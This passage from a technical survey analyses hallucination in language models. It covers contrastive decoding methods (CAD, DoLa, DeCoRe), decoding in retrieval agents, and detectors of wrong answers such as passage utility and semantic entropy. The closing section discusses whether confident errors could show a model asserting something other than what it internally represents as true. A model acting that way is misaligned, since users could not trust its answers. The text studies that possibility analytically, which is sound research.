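This is the same formula written in logits. In one of their examples, LLaMA was given a document saying that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered "Two" when asked how many times it had won. Suppose the probability of "Two" is 0.5 with the document and 0.8 without it, and the probability of "Three" is 0.4 with it and 0.1 without it. With α set to 1, "Two" gets 0.5²/0.8, or 0.31, and "Three" gets 0.4²/0.1, or 1.6, which makes "Three" about five times as probable as "Two".

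CAD helped most with models that had made little use of the supplied text. It raised LLaMA-30B's score on NQ-Swap from 9.6% to 37.7%, but the score of FLAN-T5 11B, a model tuned to follow instructions, rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%. On the unaltered passages, CAD lowered FLAN-T5's score from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute this loss to FLAN-T5's training, which included Natural Questions.

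CAD cannot distinguish a correction from a mistake. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that if a passage contains a wrong date, that date may be the token that loses the most probability when the passage is removed. CAD would then make the answer more faithful to the passage but less factual, as happens with every gain on NQ-Swap.

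### Comparing early and late layers

DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) aims at factuality instead. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, applied a model's final output step to its earlier layers to see what each would predict. In their illustration, "Seattle" is about equally probable at every depth as the capital of Washington State, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the later layers. DoLa therefore scores each token by how much it has gained:

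log q_N(y) − log q_M(y)

where q_N is the final layer's prediction and q_M an earlier layer's. At each step, the method picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, out of a range of layers that the researchers chose on validation data. It considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability. Without that rule, a token that rose from one in a million to one in a thousand would beat one that rose from 0.3 to 0.9.

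On open-ended questions from TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of LLaMA-33B's answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. The share that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, although Chuang and colleagues write that DoLa consistently improves truthfulness. Both changes occurred because the model declined to comment less often. The test counts "I have no comment" as true but uninformative, and the model gave that reply to 38.1% of the questions without DoLa and 8.2% with it. For example, without DoLa the model declined to comment on the effects of red shoes, but with DoLa it said that red shoes make it harder to hide.

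Assuming all such refusals were counted as true, 53% of LLaMA-33B's remaining answers were true, up from 39%. But it also answered many more questions, so its false answers rose from 37.5 to 43.6 per hundred questions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily false answers count against a model, as with the penalties on AA-Omniscience. For the other three LLaMA models, truthfulness rose by 4 to 12 points.

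### How DeCoRe works

The Edinburgh method, DeCoRe (decoding by contrasting retrieval heads), leaves the passage in the prompt and impairs the model's ability to read it. Gema and colleagues ranked the heads with Wu and colleagues' copying rule, which, as the later LOCOS experiments showed, misses some heads that help with reading. They then masked the top heads by multiplying their outputs by zero. DeCoRe runs the intact and masked models side by side and combines their predictions:

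p′(y) ∝ exp[(1 + α) log p_base(y) − α log p_masked(y)]

The strength α can be fixed, but the main version sets it anew at each step to the entropy of the intact model's prediction:

α = −Σ p_base(y) log p_base(y)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Gema and colleagues chose it because uncertain predictions are more often wrong. In their tests on MuSiQue without passages, the average entropy per token was 0.32 for correct answers and 0.44 for incorrect ones.

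Suppose that the intact model gives the right token a probability of 0.4, a wrong one 0.5 and a third token 0.1. Greedy decoding would choose the wrong token. The masked model gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The entropy is

α = −(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.5 log 0.5 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.94

and the three tokens get

- right: 0.4 × (0.4/0.2)^0.94 ≈ 0.77
- wrong: 0.5 × (0.5/0.7)^0.94 ≈ 0.36
- third: 0.1 × (0.1/0.1)^0.94 = 0.10

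Dividing by their sum, 1.23, gives about 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08, so the model now chooses the right token. Any α above about 0.22 would have been enough.

The entropy rule is less helpful when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose the intact model gave the wrong token a probability of 0.90 and the right one 0.08, while the masked model gave them 0.975 and 0.005. The entropy, and therefore α, would be only about 0.38. The right token would rise only to 0.20 and still lose, whereas a fixed α of 1 would raise it to 0.60. A well-remembered answer that contradicts the passage could easily fit this pattern. On average, though, the rule scored slightly higher on NQ-Swap than the best fixed α, at 66.08% against 64.88%. Reversing the contrast, with an α of −0.5, lowered the score from 60.62% to 55.75%.

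### Results on Llama3-8B

The table gives results for the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B. The DoLa column is for the version that uses later layers. A dash means the researchers did not run CAD.

| Task | Ordinary decoding | CAD | DoLa | DeCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 60.62 | 74.21 | 60.98 | 66.08 |
| Natural Questions, with passage | 69.68 | 69.83 | 69.49 | 70.66 |
| MemoTrap (macro accuracy) | 65.86 | – | 64.85 | 74.14 |
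| XSum, FactKB | 47.61 | 67.16 | 48.49 | 66.10 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | 19.90 | 18.82 | 19.92 | 19.45 |
| IFEval (whole prompts) | 70.24 | – | 70.24 | 68.39 |
| Natural Questions, from memory | 29.04 | – | 29.19 | 28.96 |
| TriviaQA | 56.58 | – | 56.50 | 56.40 |
| PopQA | 26.64 | – | 26.49 | 26.88 |

The NQ-Swap rates cannot be compared with those in the SpARE experiments, because Gema and colleagues also counted longer answers as correct if they contained the expected one. Zhao and colleagues did not test DeCoRe against SpARE.

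DeCoRe's clearest gains were on MemoTrap, NQ-Swap and the FactKB score for summaries. CAD beat it by eight points on NQ-Swap and slightly on FactKB, probably because the impaired version of the model that CAD compares against never sees the passage. With ten retrieval heads masked, Llama3-8B still gives the passage's answer 42.92% of the time, so when DeCoRe subtracts the masked model's prediction, it also removes some of the support for that answer.

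DeCoRe's advantage over CAD is that it doesn't need a separate passage to remove. Gema and colleagues left CAD out of the MemoTrap and IFEval comparisons for this reason. But Shi and colleagues had already run CAD on MemoTrap by treating the instruction as the passage, which raised LLaMA-13B's score from 23.8% to 57.1%. DeCoRe ranked first on MemoTrap in a comparison that excluded CAD, its strongest rival.

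Scores on the three recall tasks barely changed, and Gema and colleagues call the gains in factual recall marginal. On TruthfulQA's open questions, the share of true and informative answers rose from 44.55% to 53.00%, but much of this rise again came from fewer refusals. Among the questions that the model did answer, the share rose only from 60.0% to 61.5%, and the two figures cover different sets of questions. For Llama3-70B, DeCoRe had the highest truthfulness score, but the share of true and informative answers fell from 66.46% to 49.11%.

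Results for other models were similar, with smaller gains on MemoTrap. DeCoRe raised NQ-Swap scores by 3.7 points for Llama3-70B, 3.4 for Mistral-7B and 2.4 for Qwen2-7B, but CAD scored higher with all three models. On MemoTrap, Llama3-70B gained 5.6 points, while Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B each gained less than two. Qwen2-7B's FactKB score rose by eight points, but its ROUGE-L score fell by three.

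The figures in the table also come from different settings, so a user who wants one setting for every kind of question should expect less than the table suggests. Gema and colleagues tried masking 10 to 100 heads in steps of 10, and the table's scores match the best result for each task, which came from masking 10 heads for NQ-Swap and 90 for MemoTrap and FactKB. With 10 heads throughout, MemoTrap would have risen to 68.81 instead of 74.14 and FactKB to 57.50 instead of 66.10. With 90 heads throughout, NQ-Swap would have reached only 62.64, while IFEval would have dropped by ten points and TriviaQA by four.

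### Masking heads without the contrast

DeCoRe relies on the assumption that masking retrieval heads causes hallucinations. An appendix reports a test of this in Llama3-8B, with heads masked and ordinary decoding. The table gives results for random heads as an average over several selections.

| Task | No heads masked | 10 retrieval heads | 10 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 60.62 | 42.92 | 61.39 |
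| Natural Questions, with passage | 69.68 | 64.26 | 69.45 |
| XSum, FactKB | 47.61 | 36.56 | 44.52 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | 19.90 | 20.51 | 20.09 |
| TriviaQA | 56.58 | 55.77 | 56.17 |
| MemoTrap (macro accuracy) | 65.86 | 66.76 | 66.79 |

The assumption holds well for NQ-Swap. Masking ten retrieval heads out of about a thousand heads lowers the score by nearly 18 points, while masking random heads has no such effect. On TriviaQA, masking the retrieval heads lowers recall by less than a point. DeCoRe does little for recall because the masked model's recall is so close to the intact model's that contrasting the two has little effect.

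Masking lowered the summaries' FactKB score by 11 points but slightly raised their ROUGE-L score. If the masked model really does add more unsupported material, ROUGE-L did not reflect it, which is a further reason to doubt the leaderboard's choice of ROUGE-L over FactKB.

Masking did not lower accuracy on MemoTrap, which is a problem for DeCoRe because the method is supposed to work by subtracting the errors that masking causes. Masking 100 random heads raised accuracy to 74.65, as high as DeCoRe's best score, although it lowered TriviaQA to 47.04 and IFEval to 48.92. A damaged model can do well on MemoTrap because it no longer completes famous quotations correctly, much as the smallest Bloom model did well on the leaderboard. A higher MemoTrap score is therefore weak evidence that a model is making better use of its instructions.

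In another control, the full contrast was run with random heads masked instead of retrieval heads. With 10 random heads, the NQ-Swap score fell slightly, to 59.65, so DeCoRe's gain on that test depends on finding the right heads. With 90 random heads, the MemoTrap score rose by only one point, against eight with retrieval heads. But the FactKB score rose from 47.61 to 59.04, about three fifths of DeCoRe's gain, so much of the improvement in summaries comes from contrasting the model with almost any damaged copy.

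Controls like this matter because contrastive decoding can raise a score for reasons other than the intended one. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) concludes that the method does not reduce the number of objects models invent when describing images. The paper attributes the reported gains to changes in decoding behaviour and recommends comparisons with greedy decoding and with "structureless controls". DeCoRe's random heads are roughly a control of the second kind. The paper studies multimodal models, so its conclusion may not apply to text.

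### Agents that search and reason in steps

DeCoRe raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 69.84% to 74.47% on MuSiQue, whose questions need several facts, when the model reasoned step by step over the supplied passages. In *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents*, Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains persist when the model has to find the passages itself. Most of the team, including Gema and Minervini, were at Edinburgh.

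They used ReAct, a framework in which a model writes a thought, chooses an action such as a search, reads the result and repeats these steps until it writes "Finish" with an answer. An early mistake can make the later steps wrong. When Qwen2-7B was asked for the paternal grandfather of Pepin of Herstal, a Frankish ruler, it misread the retrieved passage with ordinary decoding and identified Pepin's father, Ansegisel, as the grandfather. With CAD, it read the passage correctly and then searched for Ansegisel's father.

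The table gives F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Each score is based on 500 questions, and the figure in brackets is the share of questions on which the agent reached "Finish".

| Model and test | Ordinary decoding | CAD | DoLa | DeCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, HotpotQA | 19.5 (47.9%) | 28.5 (74.5%) | 32.6 (68.2%) | 26.7 (68.2%) |
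| Qwen2-7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 43.1 (63.8%) | 51.8 (82.3%) | 42.4 (68.7%) | 49.3 (74.1%) |
| Qwen2-7B, MuSiQue | 10.3 (50.3%) | 11.3 (67.6%) | 11.9 (49.6%) | 12.0 (65.1%) |
| Llama3-8B, HotpotQA | 34.7 (62.2%) | 27.0 (50.6%) | 35.7 (62.6%) | 29.8 (54.4%) |
| Llama3-8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 54.6 (85.6%) | 51.4 (81.0%) | 55.1 (85.6%) | 46.1 (85.7%) |
| Llama3-8B, MuSiQue | 11.7 (36.4%) | 11.2 (44.4%) | 11.5 (36.1%) | 12.2 (39.3%) |

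Murphy and colleagues report that these methods improved F1 in "6 out of 6 cases". They counted the best of three decoders in each case, which was not always the same one. F1 improved in 11 of the 18 comparisons, eight of them with Qwen2-7B. If all four ways of decoding differed only by luck, one of the three new ones would still come first in all six cases about 18% of the time (0.75⁶). Qwen2-7B's largest gains are too large to be explained by luck. For Llama3-8B, the best decoder gained between half a point and one point, and half a point on 500 questions is two or three correct answers.

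Much of Qwen2-7B's gain came from completing more runs. An agent that broke the required format had to stop, and presumably scored zero. Dividing F1 by the share of completed runs gives a rough score per finished answer. For Qwen2-7B on HotpotQA, that score was 40.7 with ordinary decoding, 38.3 with CAD, 39.1 with DeCoRe and 47.8 with DoLa. The extra completions therefore account for all of the gain from CAD and DeCoRe, and for about 8 of the 13 points that DoLa gained.

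The score per finished answer was lower with CAD and DeCoRe than with ordinary decoding in all six rows of the table, but higher with DoLa in four. CAD and DeCoRe may not have made individual answers worse, because the additional questions they completed may have been harder. Still, these scores give little support to the idea that the agents did better because they read the retrieved text more faithfully. Murphy and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to better adherence to the format. A model trained to use search tools would probably finish more often anyway, leaving less for a decoder to improve.

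Llama3-8B scored lower with DeCoRe on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, for different reasons. On HotpotQA, its score fell from 34.7 to 29.8, mostly because it finished fewer runs. On 2WikiMultihopQA, its F1 fell from 54.6 to 46.1, even though it finished as often as before and retrieved a paragraph containing the answer slightly more often (85.0% of the time, up from 83.8%), so the loss must come from how it used the text.

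The researchers also tried a simpler system that retrieves one paragraph and answers immediately. All three decoders lowered Qwen2-7B's scores on all three tests, with CAD cutting its F1 on HotpotQA from 27.0 to 21.7. CAD also lowered Llama3-8B's scores on every test, while DoLa and DeCoRe hardly changed them. Murphy and colleagues blame the retrieval, because the paragraph contained the answer for only 27.8% of HotpotQA questions and 8.2% of MuSiQue questions, and a decoder can't help by following a paragraph that lacks the answer.

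That makes sense for CAD and DeCoRe but less so for DoLa, which doesn't specifically favour the retrieved text yet lowered Qwen2-7B's HotpotQA score the most, to 20.2. DoLa may work poorly with this model. In Gema and colleagues' tests, it also lowered Qwen2-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA, which was tested without a passage, from 42.77% to as low as 37.82%.

For Llama3-8B, the simple system often did better than the agent. With ordinary decoding, it scored 39.5 on HotpotQA and 15.0 on MuSiQue, higher than the agent scored with any decoder.

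### Damage to correct answers in newer models

An average over mixed questions can hide cases where a decoder turns a right answer into a wrong one. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) looked for such cases with CAD and two successors, AdaCAD and CoCoA, which adjust the strength of the contrast at each step. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Ministral-3-8B, a small open model from late 2025.

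One question asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. Both the model's stored knowledge and the passage supported the correct answer, Michael Gambon. Ordinary decoding with the passage gave that answer, but CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all gave Richard Harris, the first actor. This can happen because the formula favours answers whose probability rises when the passage is added, and an answer that is already highly probable has little room to rise. For example, if the passage lowers Gambon's probability from 0.97 to 0.88 and raises Harris's from 0.01 to 0.10, then with α set to 1, Gambon scores 0.80 (0.88²/0.97) and Harris scores 1.0 (0.10²/0.01), so the formula selects Harris even though Gambon is still more probable.

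In another case, the model was asked who voiced the Tyrannosaurus in *The Good Dinosaur*. It gave a wrong name from memory but the right one, Sam Elliott, after reading the passage. All three contrastive methods produced a third name, Woody Harrelson.

Tao and Agrawal's alternative switches between the predictions made with and without the passage. If the two agree and the one without the passage is confident, it uses that one. Otherwise, it uses the prediction with the passage if that is confident, and applies a contrast if not. It did better overall than the other methods on all three models and rarely used the contrast. This suggests that much of the benefit of these methods comes from choosing the right source at each step, the same problem SpARE leaves to its user.

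The comparison favours the researchers' own method in two ways. They set its thresholds using Llama-3.1-8B's results on the same benchmark, and they tested only questions that ordinary decoding had answered correctly either with or without the passage. CAD could therefore only do harm or have no effect, and the test can't measure how often it corrects an answer that ordinary decoding gets wrong both with and without the passage. The test does show that using CAD on every question is risky when many of the passages are unnecessary or slightly off the point.

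### Computing cost and access

Estimates of how much computation CAD needs differ because they count different things. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) puts it at twice that of ordinary decoding, since the model runs twice for every token. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) counts the tokens processed in each run. With a passage of c tokens, a question of x and an answer of y so far, ordinary decoding processes c + x + y tokens and CAD processes c + 2x + 2y, because the second run leaves out the passage. For a passage of 1,000 tokens, a question of 20 and an answer of 10, CAD processes 1,060 tokens instead of 1,030, about 3% more.

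The second figure is based on the model reprocessing all the text for each new token. In practice, systems store earlier computations, so they process the passage once and then run the model twice for each token of the answer. CAD therefore adds little computation for a short answer to a long document, but nearly doubles it for a long answer. DeCoRe's masked model also has to process the passage, so DeCoRe roughly doubles the computation for both reading the passage and generating the answer. DoLa needs only one run per token and made LLaMA models 1% to 8% slower.

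Gema and colleagues tried to reduce computation by replacing a masked Llama3-70B with Llama3-8B. This removed the gain on NQ-Swap, where the score was 75.90%, against 76.11% for ordinary decoding and 79.79% for full DeCoRe. The IFEval score fell from 77.45% to 61.37%. The replacement also requires memory for a second model, a drawback of two-model methods that *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) instead applies a contrast only at tokens where the model is very uncertain.

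For most users, lack of access to the model's internals is a bigger obstacle than the extra computation. CAD needs the model's logits, DoLa needs its intermediate layers, and DeCoRe needs control over individual heads. OpenAI does not expose the logits of GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2, so Tao and Agrawal could not run any of the contrastive methods on them and could only compare the models' ordinary answers with and without a passage. With an unhelpful passage added, both models got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it, most often when the passage contained a plausible wrong answer.

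## Predicting wrong answers from the retrieved passages

Methods such as context-aware decoding assume that the passage is worth following. Search programs often return passages that are off the point, and a system may then do better to decline the question or warn the user. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tried to identify such cases from the question and the passages alone. A model M receives a question x and a set of retrieved passages R, and gives an answer y. The task is to estimate

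P(y is wrong | x, R, M)

without knowing the right answer. The probability that M itself gives to y is a poor substitute, because a model can be almost certain of a false answer.

### How useful a passage is to one model

They hypothesize that a model's errors depend on how useful the passages are to that particular model. A passage is useful if the model answers correctly with only that passage in the prompt. The model will probably be right if at least one retrieved passage is useful, and wrong otherwise.

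One of the questions, "Who sings does he love me with Reba?", refers to "Does He Love You", a duet that the country singer Reba McEntire recorded with Linda Davis. Given a passage that names both singers, Gemma2-9B answered "Linda Davis". Given another passage about the same song, which mentions an album by Patti LaBelle, it answered "Patti LaBelle". The search program had ranked these two passages highest, so a passage that is relevant to the question may still not help the model answer it.

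To label passages for training, the researchers gave the model one passage at a time and scored each answer:

u = (a + e) / 2

Here a is 1 if a larger language model marked the answer right after comparing it with the reference, and 0 if it marked it wrong. The value e is a small entailment model's score, from 0 to 1, for how far the passage supports the answer.

| Answer | Does the passage support it? | a | e | u |
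|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | No | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row can occur when a passage reminds the model of something it learned in training.

These labels require the right answer, which a working system doesn't have. The researchers therefore trained a predictor, a small network of about 110 million parameters, to output a score s from the question and one passage. Training compares two passages for the same question. If passage i has the higher u, the loss is

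max(0, m − (sᵢ − sⱼ))

which is zero once sᵢ exceeds sⱼ by the margin m. For the two passages about Reba's duet, the trained predictor gave scores of 2.77 and −0.10. If the margin were 1, this gap of 2.87 would cost nothing, and the reverse order would cost 3.87.

A second loss term raises the score of any passage that leads to a right answer and lowers the scores of the others. It separates the two middle rows of the table, which have the same u. It also accounts for most of the method's performance, which the researchers measured by AUROC. Here, AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a riskier score than a random right one, and guessing gives 0.5. The second term alone came within 0.03 of the full method's AUROC for all three models in this comparison.

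The estimate for the whole set is the highest score of any passage in it, so the Reba question gets 2.77. The paper calls this a measure of uncertainty, although a high value means the answer is probably right.

Taking the maximum assumes that the other passages do no harm. In 12% to 15% of development questions, at least one passage on its own led to the right answer but all five together led to a wrong one. That is at least a third of the models' errors, since they got 35% to 38% of all development questions wrong, though Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata consider the number small. Many of the single-passage successes may have been lucky. If we count only right answers that the passage supported, the share of development questions falls from 12% to 15% to between 4% and 6%.

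### Semantic entropy

The main rival is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues set out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). It needs no training. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and software groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other. The entropy is

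SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the probability of group C. Ten answers with one meaning give zero, and ten equally probable answers with different meanings give log 10, or 2.30.

The result depends on the grouping. When asked how many platforms Manchester Oxford Road station has, a model correctly described five of them in all ten samples. Some samples said "Five platforms" and others described four through platforms and a terminating bay. The software put them into groups of three, three and four. If every answer counts equally, the entropy is

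−(0.3 log 0.3 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.4 log 0.4) ≈ 1.09

which wrongly suggests that the model was unsure. The passage predictor gave its best passage 1.34, a fairly high score.

Semantic entropy detects wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, which its inventors call confabulations. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are "confident and systematic".

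### Results on six datasets

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tested four models and gave each model five Wikipedia passages per question. They took 400 test questions from each of six datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, WebQuestions, SQuAD, PopQA and RefuNQ. RefuNQ includes questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who does the voice over in the Requirtion?"

The table gives average AUROC. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer, and regular entropy averages a similar measure over ten sampled answers. For p(true), the prompt contains 20 solved examples followed by the model's main answer and the ten samples, and the model classifies the main answer as true or false.

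| Method | Gemma2-9B | Gemma2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Regular entropy | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| p(true) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Passage utility | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Passage utility has the highest average score for every model. For Llama-3.1-8B, its lead over p(true) comes entirely from RefuNQ, where passage utility scores 0.81 and p(true) scores 0.67. The two methods have almost the same average on the other five datasets, with p(true) ahead on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, and passage utility ahead on SQuAD and PopQA. For the other three models, passage utility still leads by 0.03 to 0.07 when RefuNQ is excluded.

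Semantic entropy did worse compared with other methods here than in earlier studies without passages. The researchers suggest that passages make a model's answers less varied, which leaves less disagreement to measure. A later method, R2C, also relies on consistency, but is for systems that search and reason in several steps. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026) report that it improved AUROC by over 5% on average compared with the best existing methods, and improved abstention by about 5%.

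Questions that need several passages should be hard for a method that scores passages one at a time. On HotpotQA, passage utility beat p(true) for Gemma2-9B, by 0.78 to 0.75, but trailed it for the other three models. HotpotQA is a limited test of this weakness, because few of its questions required several passages. Given the correct passages, the model could answer 475 of 500 questions from a single passage and needed more than one for only 13. For six of those 13, the predictor failed to predict that the model would be right.

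### The number of model calls

With ten samples and five passages, semantic entropy takes 11 runs of the question-answering model (one for the answer and ten for the samples), each with all five passages in the prompt. It also takes 45 calls to an entailment model to compare the samples in pairs. The p(true) method takes the same 11 runs plus one more call with a very long prompt. Passage utility takes five runs of the small predictor. Perplexity takes even less computation because it uses probabilities the model has already computed.

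Yarin Gal, the semantic entropy paper's senior author, called the extra computation "a small price to pay" where reliability matters, according to the University of Oxford. His colleagues have since developed semantic entropy probes, which need less computation. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes these probes, which use the model's internal activations, as the conflict probes do.

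Passage utility does much of its computation during training. WebQuestions has 2,474 training questions, so using five passages for each requires the model to generate about 12,370 answers, all of which another model must judge. Semantic entropy, which generates ten extra answers per question, would reach the same number after 1,237 user questions. Training a passage utility predictor therefore soon saves computation in a busy system, but may never do so in a small one.

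The predictor also doesn't need the answer as input, so a system could decline a question before running the main model. The drawback is that the score is the same whichever answer the model then gives.

### Declining the riskiest questions

In selective answering, a system ranks questions by predicted risk and declines those at the top. Suppose that a model answers ten questions and the predictor gives these scores, from safest to riskiest:

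| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest passage score | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.7 | −2.5 |
| Answer | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Six of the ten answers are right, so accuracy is 60%. Declining the last three removes two wrong answers and a right one, which leaves five right out of seven, or 71%. A perfect ranking would have left six right out of seven, or 86%. The wrong answer has the higher risk score in 16 of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 16/24, or 0.67. The wrong answer in second place has such a low risk score that the system would still give it unless it declined at least nine of the ten answers.

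When Gemma2-27B answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest predicted risk, its average accuracy rose from 65% to 74%. For every 100 questions, declining the riskiest 20 would avoid about 14 wrong answers and lose about six right ones. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, as on AA-Omniscience, the net score would rise from 30 to 38.

The scores can also be used to choose passages before the model answers. Gemma2-9B was more accurate with passages that the predictor chose from a set of ten than with those that the search program ranked highest.

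### Passages that make a model confidently wrong

Llama-3.1-8B answered "Target Corporation" when asked which company the American civil rights organisation NAACP had targeted for unfair practices. The reference answer is Lockheed Aircraft Corporation. A retrieved passage described failing grades the NAACP had given Target, and nine of ten samples simply named Target, so the entropy was only 0.33. The predictor scored all three passages shown in the paper below −2.5, which correctly indicates a wrong answer. However, the question is vague, and a reader with the same passage might well have answered Target too.

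Both methods failed on the question "One Step Behind is a tribute act to which band?" Gemma2-9B answered "Furniture" in all ten samples, so the entropy was zero. The predictor gave its highest score, 3.29, to a passage about "Two Steps Behind", a song by Def Leppard. According to the paper, this passage shares many words with the question. With that passage alone, the model answered "Def Leppard", which is also wrong.

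Neither case involves a false passage. If the search returned only the altered passage in which the United States declares war on Taiwan, and the model repeated "Taiwan" in every sample, semantic entropy would be zero. Passage utility would probably miss the error too, because apart from one name the passage is the kind that leads to a right answer. A conflict probe might at least detect that the passage disagrees with the model's memory.

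Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata argue that training can teach their predictor to recognise misleading passages, but all their passages came from searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and they did not test planted false ones. Training on altered passages might help, but the predictor, like a conflict probe, could learn to spot the editing instead. The labels would also help only partly, because a wrong answer that the passage fully supports gets a u of 0.5, the same as a right answer without support. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues argue in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that many existing methods conflate factuality with faithfulness to the retrieved text, and they propose treating the two separately.

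Confident errors also occur in newer models. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) found in *When Answers Stray from Questions* that perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.62 for two Qwen3 models across four datasets. The probabilities these models assigned to their own answers therefore did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Detectors on new questions and new models

The results for passage utility depend on training the predictor on questions similar to the test questions. When Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained Gemma2-9B's predictor only on SQuAD, its average AUROC on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, WebQuestions and PopQA fell from 0.79 to 0.69, which is about the same as semantic entropy's. The p(true) method also did worse when its solved examples came from SQuAD.

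The researchers examined 50 question–passage pairs from ten WebQuestions items whose predictions had reversed when the training data changed. On unfamiliar questions, the predictor seemed to rely on how similar the question and passage were. Its scores correlated at 0.54 with the search program's relevance scores, compared with −0.32 for the predictor trained on WebQuestions. This may explain the good results on RefuNQ, which has no training questions and was always tested with a predictor trained on SQuAD. No passage is likely to closely match a question about the Requirtion, so similarity alone would be a good guide.

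Moving the predictor to a new model hurt performance much less. Gemma2-9B's predictor worked almost as well for Gemma2-27B as one trained on the larger model, and slightly better on Natural Questions (0.75 against 0.73). A developer can therefore save compute by collecting the labels from a smaller model. The result also suggests that usefulness is less specific to one model than the hypothesis implies, although these two models belong to the same family.

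Detectors that read a model's activations can lose even more performance on unfamiliar subjects. Yao and colleagues trained several on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions, then tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. For Qwen3-14B, an earlier detector called SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.817 when trained on BioASQ and 0.553 when trained on the general questions. Their own method removes the part of the answer's hidden state that points in the same direction as the question's hidden state. This part varies most between subjects. The method's AUROC fell only from 0.784 to 0.767.

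They compare these transferred detectors only with one another, but their other results let us compare them with SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy. SINdex samples ten answers and needs no training, so it doesn't rely on labelled questions from another subject. On BioASQ it scored 0.805 for Qwen3-14B, and it beat the best transferred detector on all four models, by 0.007 to 0.039. Repeated sampling may therefore be worth the extra computation when a developer has no labelled questions on a subject, even though it misses errors that a model makes every time.

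## Whether these results are evidence about honesty

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may have learned something false, or it may represent the right answer internally and assert a different one. Detectors of wrong answers don't distinguish these cases, but a model is dishonest only if it asserts something other than what it represents as true.

### Failures of accuracy, faithfulness and honesty

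An answer can be factually wrong, contradict the supplied text, or contradict what the model represents as true. Each of these failures can occur without the other two. The table shows this for a question about the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

| Passage | Model's belief | Answer | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Accuracy |
| Sydney | Canberra | Canberra | Faithfulness |
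| Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | Honesty |

Real cases where a model's answer is correct and matches the passage but is still dishonest are hard to find. The model would have to read a passage naming Canberra as Australia's capital, continue to represent Sydney as the capital, and still answer "Canberra". If the passage had changed the model's belief, the same answer would be honest, and it would get full marks on a leaderboard in both cases.

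NQ-Swap scores "Taiwan" as correct, but that answer is dishonest only if the model still represents Germany as the right answer after reading the passage and is making its own claim rather than reporting what the passage says. NQ-Swap doesn't measure whether either condition holds.

Honesty is harder to define when a model is uncertain. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) lists several ways an uncertain agent could interpret a question, such as a request for its best guess or for its confidence in each possible answer. The paper defines honesty as giving the best guess. By that definition, a model that assigns Germany a probability of 30% and every other country a lower one is honest when it answers "Germany". Giving only that answer can still mislead a user who assumes the model is confident.

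### The argument for dishonesty

Some of the findings on hallucination suggest an argument that models are being dishonest:

1. The model internally represents the truth, or the conflict between the passage and its memory.
2. It could report what it represents.
3. It asserts something else, speaking for itself.
4. Therefore it asserts something that it does not represent as true.

The conflict probes are the obvious evidence for an internal representation, although they may have partly detected that passages had been edited. Even a perfect probe would show only that the model detects a conflict between the passage and its stored knowledge. If the model then treats the passage as the better source, it can honestly answer "Taiwan". Evidence about honesty would have to show which answer the model takes to be true.

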